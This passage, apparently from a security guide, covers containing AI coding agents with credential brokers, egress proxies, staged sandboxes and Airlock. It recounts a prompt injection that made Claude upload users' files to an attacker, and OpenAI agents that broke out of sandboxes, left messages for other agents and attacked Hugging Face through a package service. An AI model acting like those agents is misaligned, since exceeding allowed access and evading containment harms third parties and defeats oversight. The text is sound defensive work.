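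Early discovery helps most with the 90-day key. If nobody noticed the theft, that key would work for almost 90 days, but the exposure of the other two credentials wouldn't change.

The exposure is 55 minutes only if the script can't get another token. If the sandbox can renew its token until the session ends, as it can with the metadata service or many vaults, the script could copy a new token at minute 30 that works until minute 90. The exposure would then be 85 minutes, so a team that relies on short-lived tokens should also control who can renew them.

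A script may need only a few of its 250 requests to push a bad change, so the broker should restrict which requests it accepts as well as how many. It should refuse requests to create new credentials, because those credentials could keep working after the session ends.

It is realistic to assume that a stolen credential goes undiscovered for three weeks. In August 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, disclosed that an attacker had found one of its deployed agents and obtained the agent's model API key by asking for it (METR, 2026). The attacker used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits, or nearly $29,000 a day, which the model's developer had given METR for free. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* adds that METR found no evidence that the attacker had accessed sensitive information.

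METR says the delay was partly because its staff were accustomed to heavy usage. Its evaluations consume many tokens and often produce rate-limit errors that don't indicate a problem. Other organisations that run many agents may also struggle to spot stolen usage, since it looks much like their own.

With a broker, the agent could have revealed only a placeholder, but the misuse might not have ended quickly. The attacker had also added an SSH key to keep access to the system, and a permanently deployed agent does not stop after 30 minutes. At 10 requests a minute, an attacker with three weeks of access could send about 302,000 requests through a broker. A broker for long-running agents therefore needs a spending limit or a total request limit as well as a rate limit.

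### Choosing a placement

For each credential, the company should ask what is the worst an attacker could do with a copy before it expired or somebody noticed. If the attacker could do no harm, as with a key for a test service that holds no real data, even a long-lived key can stay in the sandbox. If the company could tolerate an hour of misuse but not three weeks, a short-lived, narrow token is enough.

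If a copied token would do too much harm even within an hour, the credential should be kept in a broker. If the company also couldn't accept arbitrary requests through the broker for the rest of the session, it should use a tool that performs only the required operation, or have a person perform that step after the session. Publishing a package or changing a production database should be handled this way. Keys that sign without leaving their device are worth considering where the service supports them, especially if one broker would otherwise hold many credentials.

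The cost of the broker matters too. It is worth paying for when

```
expected thefts per year × (harm from a copy − harm through the broker) > yearly cost of the broker
```

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company runs 20,000 sessions a year and one in 10,000 runs code that steals a token. The company should expect two thefts a year. If a copied repository token costs $50,000 more than misuse through a broker, the broker is worth up to $100,000 a year. Under the same assumptions, a team that runs 100 upgrades a year would gain only $500 a year. That wouldn't cover the cost of building a broker, but it might justify using one included with the team's sandbox product.

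A company that builds its own broker also needs certificates, an up-to-date list of hosts for each credential, and code that safely handles hostile input. A flaw in that code could expose every credential the broker holds, which is a good reason to prefer an existing broker.

In the dependency upgrade, the model API key should stay with the harness outside the sandbox. The repository token can change the company's code, so it should be kept in a broker that accepts requests only for this repository, or in a tool that pushes only this branch. The registry token needs only download access. If the company already has a broker, adding this token to it takes little work. If it doesn't, it is reasonable to put a one-hour token in the sandbox, limited to the packages the project needs, because the install script can read many of those packages there anyway.

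## What can the code still do through connections it is allowed to make?

If a broker holds the repository token, the install script can't copy the token, but it can still send GitHub requests that the broker authenticates with it. If the token and the broker permit it, the script could push a malicious change, read the company's other repositories or create a new credential. The script loses access through the broker when the session ends, but any change it pushed or credential it created will remain.

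### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a similar problem destroyed billing records at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

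The compiler had permissions from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, but it could not specify to the operating system which set to use for a particular file. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy.

Having the compiler check file names would not have solved this. The directory held other sensitive files, the list of forbidden names would have needed constant updating, and some users had good reasons to write there. Tymshare let the compiler choose between its two sets of permissions, but some programs needed more than two. The rules also kept growing, and the last version Hardy wrote down needed 14 ANDs and ORs to decide whether a program could open a file.

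Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, which in this case both identify a file and authorise the holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name, and the compiler would have a separate capability for its statistics file. A user without the right to change the billing file would not have a capability for it, and so could not pass one to the compiler. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control systems and capabilities are fundamentally different.

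A credential broker can become a confused deputy in the same way, because it adds its authority to requests that the sandbox chooses. If the broker adds the repository token to every request for GitHub, a request to read the payroll code will succeed even though nobody meant the upgrade to have that access. GitHub receives a valid token, and the request doesn't show that an install script chose the repository.

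Placeholders solve only part of this problem. The broker adds the token only to requests that include the placeholder, so no request gets it by accident. But the placeholder identifies only the credential, not the operation, and the install script can read it as easily as git can. Giving git its own capability wouldn't help if both programs run under the same account. The broker therefore can't reliably distinguish git's requests from the script's, so the company has to limit what any request from the sandbox can do.

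Jin and colleagues kept CapSeal's HTTP capabilities narrow because, they argue, an ordinary forwarding proxy would let an agent redirect requests and change their contents even if the agent never saw the secret.

### The Files API case

An attacker may not need the company's credential. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports that the security firm PromptArmor found such a case two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork. By default, code in Cowork's virtual machine could contact only a short list of domains. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) explains that this list was meant to stop prompt injections from sending out users' data.

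Anthropic's own API was on the list because Cowork can't work without it. That API includes the Files API, which lets customers upload files to their accounts. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account, without needing anyone's approval. PromptArmor first showed this with Claude Haiku, Anthropic's weakest model at the time, but Opus 4.5, then its most capable, was also vulnerable.

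Anthropic says the sandbox worked as designed. The egress proxy let the connection through because its destination was on the allowlist. The design relied on data sent to Anthropic staying under the user's control, but anybody can open an Anthropic account. According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the same weakness in Claude's chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it.

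A credential broker alone would not have prevented this attack, because it didn't use any of the victim's credentials. Besides rules in the broker that stop the script from using the company's credentials for the attacker's purposes, the proxy needs a rule that stops the script from sending out the company's data with the attacker's credentials.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy that decrypts traffic to its API and accepts only requests carrying the session token issued to that virtual machine, so requests with an attacker's key are rejected. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put it inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. A proxy on the user's computer could also identify which virtual machine sent a request, and it would be harder to disable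 for code with root access inside the virtual machine.

Anthropic now regards each allowlist entry as permission to use every function the destination offers, whereas it previously thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations. In the dependency upgrade, if the company allows `github.com` without further limits, the install script can use its author's own GitHub token to push the private source code to its author's repository.

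Anthropic also warns that checking the logs afterwards may reveal nothing unusual, because the logs record only a successful, authorised API call. That is a good reason to refuse such requests when they arrive.

### Limits on what a request can do

The most direct control is a rule on each HTTP request's method (such as GET to read something or POST to submit data) and path (which identifies the resource). Wang and Zheng consider such rules useful because an agent with a legitimate reason to contact a host may also be able to reach an attacker's resources there. For HTTPS, the proxy has to decrypt the request to see its method and path.

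Such rules are hard to write because a POST request can be either a read or a write. Git uses POST both to download code and to push it, so a rule that treats every POST as a write would stop the agent from cloning the repository. GitHub's GraphQL interface is harder to filter because it accepts both reads and writes as POST requests to the same path. The proxy would have to parse each query to tell them apart, so it is easier to block the interface.

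GitHub also enforces the token's scope. If the company gives the token no administrative rights, the script can't use it to add a deploy key, which is an SSH key for a single repository that could keep working for years. But GitHub's scopes are fairly coarse, so a token that can push to one branch can usually push to the others too, unless the company protects them with separate rules.

If a session's token can read a private repository and write to a public one, the script can publish private code using only permitted requests. Restricting each session to one repository prevents this, but some tasks involve several, such as when a change to an internal library requires changes to the programs that use it.

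Rate limits control the number of requests better than the harm those requests can do. The broker in the earlier example accepted up to 250 requests before the session ended. If each response can contain 1 MB, the script could read 250 MB, which is more than the source code of most projects. A limit on total data would help, but a stolen token may be only 40 characters long and fit in one request.

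Spending limits work well when the harm is mainly financial. A limit of $10 per session on a paid service caps what hostile code in one session can spend there. But the same malicious package might run in 1,000 sessions and spend $10,000, so the company also needs a limit across all sessions.

Separating reads from writes lets a team give agents more access safely. Anthropic notes that an agent with read-only access to a database can be used much more widely than one that can change production data. Cowork lets users share a folder as read-only, as writable, or as writable without permission to delete. But read-only access doesn't keep data confidential, because hostile code that can read a customer database may be able to send the records out through another connection.

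Human approval is best kept for a few writes with serious consequences. CapSeal can require it before granting a capability. In Tracekit Box, a connection to an unlisted host waits up to two minutes for a person's answer, and Ghosh allows at most 16 pending requests and 30 new ones a minute, so hostile code can't send the approver thousands of requests at once. Thirty a minute is still far more than anyone could consider carefully, and users approve nearly every prompt they see. The approver also sees which host the sandbox is trying to contact but not what it will send. For the dependency upgrade, it is better to ask for approval when a developer merges the branch, because the developer can then read the complete change.

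### A policy for the dependency upgrade

Suppose the private repository is `example/shop` and the company runs its own package registry at `npm.example.com`, which also keeps copies of public packages. The broker and the egress proxy are one program outside the sandbox, and that program decrypts traffic to both hosts. A suitable policy would be:

```
Session: 30 minutes. Refuse every request that is not listed.
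Refuse any credential except this session's placeholders.

github.com, using the repository token
  GET  /example/shop.git/info/refs          needed by clone and push
  POST /example/shop.git/git-upload-pack    clone; at most 20 requests
  POST /example/shop.git/git-receive-pack   push; at most 5 MB;

may only create agent/upgrade-42

npm.example.com, using the registry token
  GET  any package                          at most 3,000 requests
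```

The GitHub token covers only this repository and has no administrative rights, so GitHub will refuse some of the requests that the broker lets through by mistake.

| Request from the sandbox | Decision | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clone `example/shop` | Admit | The task needs the source code |
| Download the new package version | Admit | The registry rule permits it |
| Create the branch `agent/upgrade-42` | Admit | This is the agent's result |
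| Push to `main`, or delete another branch | Refuse | The push rule names one new branch |
| Clone `example/payroll` | Refuse | The path is not listed, and the token doesn't cover it |
| Add a deploy key to `example/shop` | Refuse | `api.github.com` is not listed, and the token lacks the right |
| Push the source code to the attacker's repository | Refuse | Neither the path nor the attacker's token is acceptable |
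| Publish a package | Refuse | The registry rule permits only downloads |
| Put malicious code on `agent/upgrade-42` | Admit | The broker can't judge the code |

The path of a push request doesn't include the branch name, so the broker has to read the beginning of the request's body. Git lists each branch in that part with its old and new commits, and an old commit of all zeros means that the branch doesn't exist yet. The broker can therefore allow new branches and block pushes that would overwrite existing ones, without examining the code. If the install script creates the branch first, the agent's own push will fail, which at least gives the company a sign that something is wrong.

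The registry rule is looser because the new version may bring in packages nobody listed beforehand. This is acceptable here because the company runs the registry, so an outsider can't see which names the script requests. With a public registry, a narrower list would be safer. The rule also blocks npm's security audit, which normally runs during installation and sends the list of dependencies in a POST request. The company can run the audit elsewhere.

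The table's last row describes the most important gap. GitHub's build service may run the malicious code before a reviewer has a chance to catch it. Many companies build every new branch automatically and give the build access to other secrets. GitHub requires an extra permission to change the files that define these builds, and Tracekit Box asks for consent before it copies changes to those files out of the sandbox. Neither measure is enough, because a build that runs the project's tests will also run any malicious code the script has added to them, even if the build definition is unchanged. The company should build the agent's branches without secrets until somebody has reviewed them.

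### What an egress proxy must check

The policy relies on the proxy connecting to the real `github.com`, and not to whatever destination the sandbox has labelled with that name. Ghosh's proxy shows the main checks, in this order for a host on the allowlist:

1. The sandbox must have no other route out. In a cloud deployment, Anthropic recommends firewall rules that block every other connection.
2. The proxy must check the name before looking up its address. A lookup sends the name to servers that the domain's owner may control, so a name made up by hostile code can carry data out even if the proxy then refuses the connection.
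3. The proxy must look up the address itself and refuse internal ones. These include the host's own addresses, private networks and the cloud metadata service. An outside domain can point to an internal address, so checking the name alone isn't enough. The proxy also has to recognise the same address in different notations.
4. The proxy must connect to the address that it checked. If it looked the name up again, it might get a different answer.
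5. The proxy must compare the host that the program requested with the server name at the start of the encrypted connection. Tracekit Box requires an exact match and refuses connections that hide the name.

The second check addresses a failure that Ghosh cites from a September 2026 OpenAI report. A research agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot through name lookups, which the network filter didn't cover.

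The third check can miss the host's public address. On many cloud machines, the provider translates that address into an internal one, so the public address doesn't appear in the machine's settings. The operator has to add it to the proxy's list of refused addresses, or the sandbox may be able to reach services on the host.

Wang and Zheng's Sandlock handles the fourth check differently, by looking up each permitted host's address once, when the sandbox starts, and using it for the rest of the session. This prevents later changes to the lookup result from redirecting a connection, but a long session may fail if a service moves to another address.

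Even the fifth check leaves a gap when the proxy doesn't decrypt the connection. Large hosting networks serve many sites from the same machines, so a program can give an allowed name at the start of the connection and then ask for a different site inside the encrypted request. This is called domain fronting. Anthropic warns that its sandbox runtime has this weakness by default because its proxy relies on the name the program supplies. To close the gap, the proxy has to decrypt the request and compare the two names. Some hosting networks refuse mismatched names themselves, but the company shouldn't depend on every allowed service doing so.

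### Allowed hosts that pass data on

A proxy that passes all these checks can still let data reach an attacker through a legitimate service. Some services store what they receive where other people can read it, as in the Files API case. Others contact a third party for the caller.

Ghosh's example of the second kind is the public Go module proxy, from which programs written in Go download their dependencies. It fetches a module from whatever host the module's name specifies. Hostile code can put private data in that name, and the module proxy will pass it to a host the sandbox couldn't contact directly. Ghosh says the only fix is a smaller allowlist.

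Restricting HTTP methods doesn't solve this, because downloading a module is a GET request and the data is in its path. A company could replace the public service with its own copy containing only approved modules. The copy would reject requests for unknown names instead of passing them on. This takes more maintenance, and somebody has to approve each new module before an agent can use it.

Before adding a host to the allowlist, the company should therefore check whether the host publishes or forwards anything that callers send. If it does, the company should tightly restrict which of the host's paths are allowed, or block the host in sessions with private data. According to Anthropic's guide, agents with broad credentials for an allowed domain need particular care, because those credentials may give access to functions that make further network requests.

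### Do strict rules make agents useless?

A policy as narrow as the one above will sometimes block legitimate work. During the upgrade, the agent might need to read a migration guide on the package's website, or the install script might download a compiled file from another host. Wang and Zheng point out that nobody can list all of an agent's needs beforehand. If a developer has to deal with each blocked connection, the agent may save little time, and the team will be tempted to loosen the rules for every session.

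Strict rules add some delay, but their main drawback is that they block legitimate work. In Wang and Zheng's test, checking each message against host rules raised the median round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds, while a call to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second. Decrypting requests adds more delay than this check.

Splitting the task can recover some of that work. Wang and Zheng build on Willison's observation that an agent is most dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A single step often needs all three, but a task can be divided so that no stage has them all. Sandlock lets developers chain several sandboxes, each with its own access to files and the network.

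The dependency upgrade could have four stages:

| Stage | What it can read | What it can contact | What it runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Public release notes and guides | The open web | Tools for searching and reading |
| Download | The list of dependencies | The package registry, for downloads only | npm with install scripts turned off |
| Build and test | The private source code, the packages and the research notes | Nothing | The install script and the tests |
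| Push | The finished changes | GitHub, to create one branch | A fixed program that runs no code from the repository |

The research stage can have almost unrestricted web access because it holds no private code or credentials. The install script runs only in the third stage, where it can read the source code but can't send it anywhere. The agent can still use the language model in that stage because the harness runs outside the sandbox. But the harness must not offer the model a web search tool then, because a prompt injection could make the model put private code in a search query. For the same reason, the harness should start a new conversation if it returns to research after the build.

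Wang and Zheng caution that their system controls what each stage can access, but not the data one stage passes to the next. Research notes could contain a prompt injection that leads the agent to write bad code in the build stage, even though the agent couldn't send the source code out from that stage. They also note that the developer has to choose the right stages, because Sandlock will enforce even a poor division. Their tests confirmed that one stage couldn't read a private folder that another could, but didn't measure how many real tasks can be split this way.

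Dependency upgrades are fairly easy to split because most downloads happen before the build. If the install script needs a compiled file from another host, the download stage can fetch it in advance and check it against a known fingerprint. Debugging is harder to split because an agent that sees an unfamiliar error in private code may search for it, try a fix and search again. Each search would carry information from the private stage to the open web, so a person would have to check the query first, or the agent would have to work from documentation the research stage had already collected.

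## What happens when a trusted component fails?

Splitting the dependency upgrade into stages protects the source code only if the egress proxy enforces each stage's limits. The proxy, the credential broker and every service on the allowlist can have flaws. In 2026, failures in such components affected sandboxes at OpenAI, Vercel and Docker, and none of these failures depended on a hypervisor flaw.

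### A package service with its own internet access

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service, so that the agents could install software without contacting public registries. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says this arrangement balanced security and usefulness, given its understanding of the threat at the time.

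The design depended on the package service, Artifactory, only delivering packages. Previously unknown flaws in Artifactory let the agents use its internet connection. The agents found login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no impact on its own customers' data.

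The service had already weakened the separation between sandboxes. Many sandboxes used the same Artifactory login, and in May agents began leaving files there with messages for agents in other sandboxes. The login allowed them to write files, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw.

OpenAI also had warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert and staff traced the activity to an evaluation that was using Artifactory to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop. By 5 July, agents had taken administrator control of the service and overloaded it. OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared login from new jobs, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents started to exploit a different flaw in the same product. These changes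 had addressed the known flaws, but the design still relied on Artifactory having no others.

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) describes the escape as taking an hour. That figure is a poor guide to how long agents would need to break through an unfamiliar service, because they had been probing Artifactory since May, and the research model behind most of the attack had trained while the message board and internet access were available.

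### Approvals that no longer matched the destination

Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports on a network-filtering flaw in Vercel Sandbox that the security startup AIR disclosed in October. The filter checked which servers the sandbox contacted, but hostile code could make an approved server pass data on to an unapproved one. AIR demonstrated this with its own server. It found no evidence that attackers had used the flaw but could not rule it out. According to AIR, Vercel said it needed time to work out a fix. Vercel had not answered Smalley's request for comment when the article appeared, so this account relies on AIR.

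Docker Sandboxes recorded which hosts a developer had approved for each credential, but its proxy did not enforce that record for third-party kits (packaged agent configurations). According to Docker's notice, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), someone who controlled a kit could make the proxy send a stored key to any host they chose. The attack required the developer to have already approved the service and then launched the modified kit. The notice lists the flaw's severity as 5.6 out of 10, or medium.

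Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, written by the researcher who found the flaw, explains that a careful developer might still have lost a key because the kit could be harmless when the developer approved it and turn malicious in a later update. Trivy users had a similar problem when version tags they relied on began pointing to different code.

Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0, released on 30 November. It had tightened a related rule four weeks earlier, in version 0.51.0. According to its release notes, the proxy no longer fills in custom secrets that have no listed destination.

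The researcher demonstrated the theft with a test key for Anthropic's service. According to PCQuest, the same code handled credentials for 13 services, including OpenAI and GitHub, but the findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the logs did not show that the proxy had added a key to the request. Individual developers may therefore be unable to tell from the logs whether their own keys were stolen.

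| Failure | Assumption that broke | What happened | What remained only possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's package service | The service would only deliver packages | Agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face | For OpenAI's own customers, harm that the company says did not occur |
| Vercel's network filter | Checking the sandbox's own connections was enough | Researchers sent data to their own server in a demonstration | Theft of real customers' data |
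| Docker's credential proxy | A key would go only to hosts that the developer had approved | A researcher redirected a test key | Theft of real keys for any of the 13 services |

### What an allowlist entry gives away

According to GitLab, the main lesson of the OpenAI incident is that if hostile code can take over a service on the allowlist, it can reach everything that service can reach. The Files API case showed that an attacker can steal data using only the ordinary functions of an allowed service. At OpenAI, the agents also used functions that the service was never meant to offer them.

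In the dependency upgrade, the company's registry at `npm.example.com` is in the same position as Artifactory. It has to contact the public registry to copy packages, it holds the company's private packages, and every project installs packages from it. An install script that took over the registry could send out the source code through the registry's internet connection. The script could also replace a package that hundreds of other projects use, which would do far more harm than a bad change on one branch.

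The policy for the upgrade allows only downloads from the registry. That rule is still worth having because it keeps hostile code away from the functions for publishing packages and managing accounts. But the part of the registry that handles downloads can also have flaws, and OpenAI's restrictions on requests in early July stopped the agents only briefly.

Before adding a service, the company should therefore ask which other systems it can contact, what it has permission to change, and who repairs its flaws. Hostile code would gain much less from a copy of the registry that holds only packages fetched in advance and has no internet connection while agents are using it, but somebody would have to fetch the new version before the upgrade starts. The company can't make such changes to GitHub and has to rely on GitHub's own security.

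### Has standard isolation held?

In May, Anthropic reported that the hypervisor, the seccomp filter and gVisor had been dependable across its products, while the proxy it wrote itself had failed. It attributed this to capable attackers having tested the standard components for much longer. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) argues, however, that existing isolation is not sufficient for agents. It cites both agents that escaped from containers and virtual machines and flaws published in gVisor's network code.

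Anthropic's statement covers one company's experience up to May, and later evidence points the other way. On 9 July, two of OpenAI's agents separately broke out of their sandboxes and gained root in the virtual machines that contained them. One of the agents then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. It got out only by going through Artifactory, which the controls allowed as an exception.

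Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* reports that Vercel later confirmed a previously unknown flaw in KVM, the hypervisor that Firecracker depends on. According to the notice from Vercel's bug bounty programme, code in a microVM could take over the host and read or change other customers' data. Vercel paid the researcher, Paulos Yibelo, $50,000. No technical details or confirmed attacks were public at the time, so the flaw is hard to assess from outside. Google paid another researcher $250,000 for a different escape from KVM.

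Such a flaw could defeat Vercel's firewall as well as the microVM, because the firewall also runs on the host. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* describes how the firewall enforces the network rules there and can add credentials to requests.

Anthropic's practical advice still seems right. A company that wrote its own hypervisor would almost certainly end up with one less secure than KVM, and the failures at OpenAI, Vercel and Docker all involved a network filter, a credential proxy or an allowed service. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* warns that hostile code needs only one network path that the security model left out. But a good record against past attackers is weak evidence that a component will withstand agents that can search for new flaws for days, as OpenAI's did.

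Abdollahi and colleagues also overstate their case by citing some escapes that came from configuration mistakes, which reveal little about the isolation technology itself. Airlock adds about 9,500 lines of new code, by their own count, to components that its users must trust, and this is the sort of custom code that failed at Anthropic.

### Limiting the damage from one failure

A company can't prevent every flaw in its broker, but it can limit what one flaw exposes by giving each session its own broker. Suppose the company runs 200 upgrades at the same time, each with a repository token and a registry token. If they all shared a broker, a flaw that let hostile code read its memory could expose all 400 tokens. With separate brokers, hostile code in one session could use the same flaw to read only that session's two tokens.

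A separate broker also shuts down with its session. An attacker who controlled a shared broker could collect the tokens of every later session, perhaps for months. With one broker per session, the attacker has to compromise each new broker. That may not be difficult if the same malicious package runs in all 200 sessions, because every broker has the same flaw. Separate brokers therefore mainly protect sessions that never ran the hostile code.

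The broker should receive only its own session's tokens. If it can log in to the company's secret store and request others, an attacker who takes over the broker can do the same. The control plane can instead fetch the two tokens and pass them to the broker when the session starts.

Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a hosted product with some of this separation. Each sandbox has its own certificate authority with a unique private key, and operators can give each sandbox its own network rules and credentials. In Cloudflare's example, each session has its own credential, but a single program looks up these credentials by sandbox identifier. A flaw in that program might expose every credential it can look up.

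The brokers should also run on a different machine from the sandboxes, because a flaw like the one in KVM could expose every broker on the sandboxes' host. Giving each broker its own microVM there would add little memory overhead. Agache and colleagues measured less than 5 MB for each Firecracker microVM, so 200 brokers would need less than 1 GB beyond the memory that the brokers and their kernels use.

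The second safeguard is a firewall behind the proxy or broker. In the dependency upgrade, it would let the broker's machine contact only GitHub and the company's registry. If a flaw like Docker's made the broker try to send a token to an attacker's server, the firewall would block the connection.

A firewall can back up a failed proxy only if the two get their rules from different sources. Docker's proxy accepted a new destination from a modified kit, and a firewall configured from the same kit would have accepted it too. Suppose an attack gets past the proxy one time in 1,000 and past the firewall one time in 100. If the two fail independently, an attack gets past both one time in 100,000. But if a single mistake in a shared settings file opens both, the firewall adds no protection against that mistake. OpenAI lists the independence of security controls among the lessons of its incident.

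A firewall that blocks everything except the connection to the proxy also stops traffic that doesn't go through the proxy. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) records an earlier flaw in Docker Sandboxes, which applied the allowlist to web traffic but not to name lookups. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) reports that BeyondTrust found the same gap in AgentCore's code sandbox, in a mode that was supposed to have no network access.

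Amazon decided this was intended behaviour. It advised customers who need complete isolation to run the sandbox in a private network and filter name lookups with a separate firewall. Intended or not, the behaviour lets data leave the sandbox, so a company should test what "no network access" permits before relying on it.

The firewall filters by address, not by account, so it can't distinguish the company's GitHub repository from an attacker's. It also would not have stopped the leak that AIR demonstrated, because the sandbox contacted only an approved server. If the company runs the approved service itself, it can use a second firewall to restrict that service's outbound connections. If Artifactory had been able to contact only the package registries it copied from, OpenAI's agents would probably not have reached Hugging Face through it.

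### How Airlock protects credentials from the host

Airlock, which researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft presented in November 2026, addresses the case where hostile code takes over the host. It runs the agent and its supervising program in two confidential virtual machines. The processor and a small layer of firmware protect these machines' memory from the host's operating system and hypervisor, even if an attacker controls both.

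The supervisor comes from OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running agents under fixed policies, and acts as both an egress proxy and a credential broker.

```
[ agent + its code ]  <-->  [ supervisor + credentials ]  <-->  network, disk
   agent's VM                  Airlock VM

The host can't read the memory that connects the two VMs.
```

When a program calls GitHub's API, a helper process in the agent's virtual machine intercepts the connection attempt. It passes the attempt to the supervisor in the Airlock machine through memory that only the two machines share. The supervisor checks the request and inserts the real credential, as other brokers do, and opens the connection from the Airlock machine's own network interface.

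If the install script takes over the kernel of the agent's virtual machine, it can stop the helper process or forge its messages. But the machine has no other usable connection to a network or disk, so every request still has to go through the supervisor, which treats it as untrusted. The script can use the credentials for requests that the policy allows, as with any broker, but it can't read the credentials themselves.

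If the script also takes over the host, it could copy the tokens of an ordinary broker running there. Under Airlock, the host can't read the supervisor's memory or connect a third machine to the channel between the supervisor and the agent's machine. The firmware pairs the two before the agent starts, and neither the host nor the agent's machine can change the pairing afterwards.

Moving the broker to another computer would not provide this last property, because an attacker on the sandboxes' host could still send requests through the remote broker.

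Airlock also records the agent's activity in an online ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new HTTPS connection opens only after its record is in the ledger. An attacker who later took over the supervisor could therefore hide at most the last few seconds of file accesses, name lookups and unencrypted web requests.

Users still have to trust the processor, the firmware and everything in the Airlock machine, including its Linux kernel. A remote check called attestation can confirm which software that machine started with, but not that the software has no flaws or that nobody has taken it over since. The threat model excludes physical attacks, attempts to interrupt service, mistakes in the agent's work and some covert channels. It also excludes misuse of authorised services, the exclusion that matters most for the failures of 2026.

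| Failure in 2026 | Would Airlock have limited the harm? |
| --- | --- |
| Flaw in KVM that gives a guest control of the host | Yes. The host can't read the credentials or change the policy |
| OpenAI's agents gaining root in the machine around their sandbox | Yes. The supervisor runs in a different machine |
| OpenAI's package service giving agents internet access | No. The policy would have authorised the service |
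| An approved server passing on data from Vercel Sandbox | No, for the same reason |
| Docker's proxy sending a key to the wrong host | No. A supervisor with the same flaw would do the same |

### Side channels and covert channels

A side channel leaks information by accident, through effects such as timing. In a covert channel, one program deliberately varies its behaviour to produce similar effects, and a cooperating program measures them. The install script would need a side channel to learn a token from the broker, because the broker isn't deliberately sending it. The script could use a covert channel to pass the source code to an accomplice's program on the same host.

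Airlock reduces these opportunities but doesn't remove them. The agent's virtual machine still needs the host when it reads or writes certain device settings. Hostile code could encode data in those settings or in the timing of the reads and writes, and an attacker who controls the host could record it. Programs that share a processor may also measurably affect each other's speed.

Even a very slow channel can leak a credential. A 40-character token is 320 bits, so at one bit per second it would leak in a little over five minutes. The install script in the dependency upgrade has 25 minutes. At the same rate, 5 MB of source code would take about 463 days.

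If a broker on another computer holds the token, the malicious code doesn't share a processor with it, and the agent's machine has no token to leak. When several customers share a host, Agache and colleagues recommend turning off the feature that lets two programs run on one processor core at the same time, although this reduces the processor's capacity somewhat. Giving each customer a separate computer protects better but costs more.

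A company that runs only its own upgrades can reasonably leave side channels out of its threat model, because an attacker who writes an install script will usually have easier ways to steal something. Leaving them out is harder to justify for a provider that runs many customers' agents on one computer.

### What stronger isolation costs

When Abdollahi and colleagues built their Airlock prototype, no commercially available processor had the Arm extensions it needs. They used an emulator to check that the system worked and measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+ computer board. The board's chip lacks these protective extensions, so the team imitated them in software. The measurements are therefore estimates of Airlock's speed, and they don't test whether its protection withstands an attack.

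Data moved between the agent and the supervisor 51–70% more slowly than between two programs in a single confidential virtual machine. The slowest rate was still 4.1 gigabits per second, and the board's network port carries only 2.5, so the network would be the bottleneck for internet traffic. Short messages were about as fast in both setups. Most file operations slowed by no more than 14%, but when a program forced each small write onto the disk, the typical write took 2.5 times as long.

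The researchers also ran 12 agent tasks six times each. The average task took 91.4 seconds with Airlock and 85.7 seconds without, an increase of 7%. Local work took 33% longer, but the agents spent more than 70% of the total time waiting for the language model. Recording everything in the ledger raised the average to 95.0 seconds, 11% longer than without Airlock. These comparisons exclude the overhead of confidential virtual machines, because the version without Airlock also ran in one.

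Measurements of gVisor and Firecracker used different programs and hardware, so their figures don't form a ranking:

| Technology | Measured cost | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gVisor, 2019 | Simple system calls at least 2.2 times as slow; large downloads 2.8 times; opening and closing files on outside storage 216 times | An ordinary container |
| Firecracker, 2020 | About 125 milliseconds to start; less than 5 MB of extra memory; about 13,000 small disk reads a second | Hardware capable of more than 340,000 reads a second |
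| Airlock, 2026 | Agent tasks 7% longer, or 11% with the ledger | The same software in one confidential virtual machine |

The gVisor figures come from *The True Cost of Containing* (Young and colleagues, 2019), and the Firecracker figures from Agache and colleagues. Both products have changed since, so a team should measure its own workloads before choosing.

How much these delays matter depends on what the agent does. Starting a microVM adds 125 milliseconds to a 30-minute upgrade, too little to notice. Opening files could matter more, because npm installs thousands of small ones. If an installation opens 50,000 files at the normal 2 microseconds each, the total is a tenth of a second, but at 216 times that, it would be about 22 seconds. Keeping the files in gVisor's own temporary storage reduces the delay.

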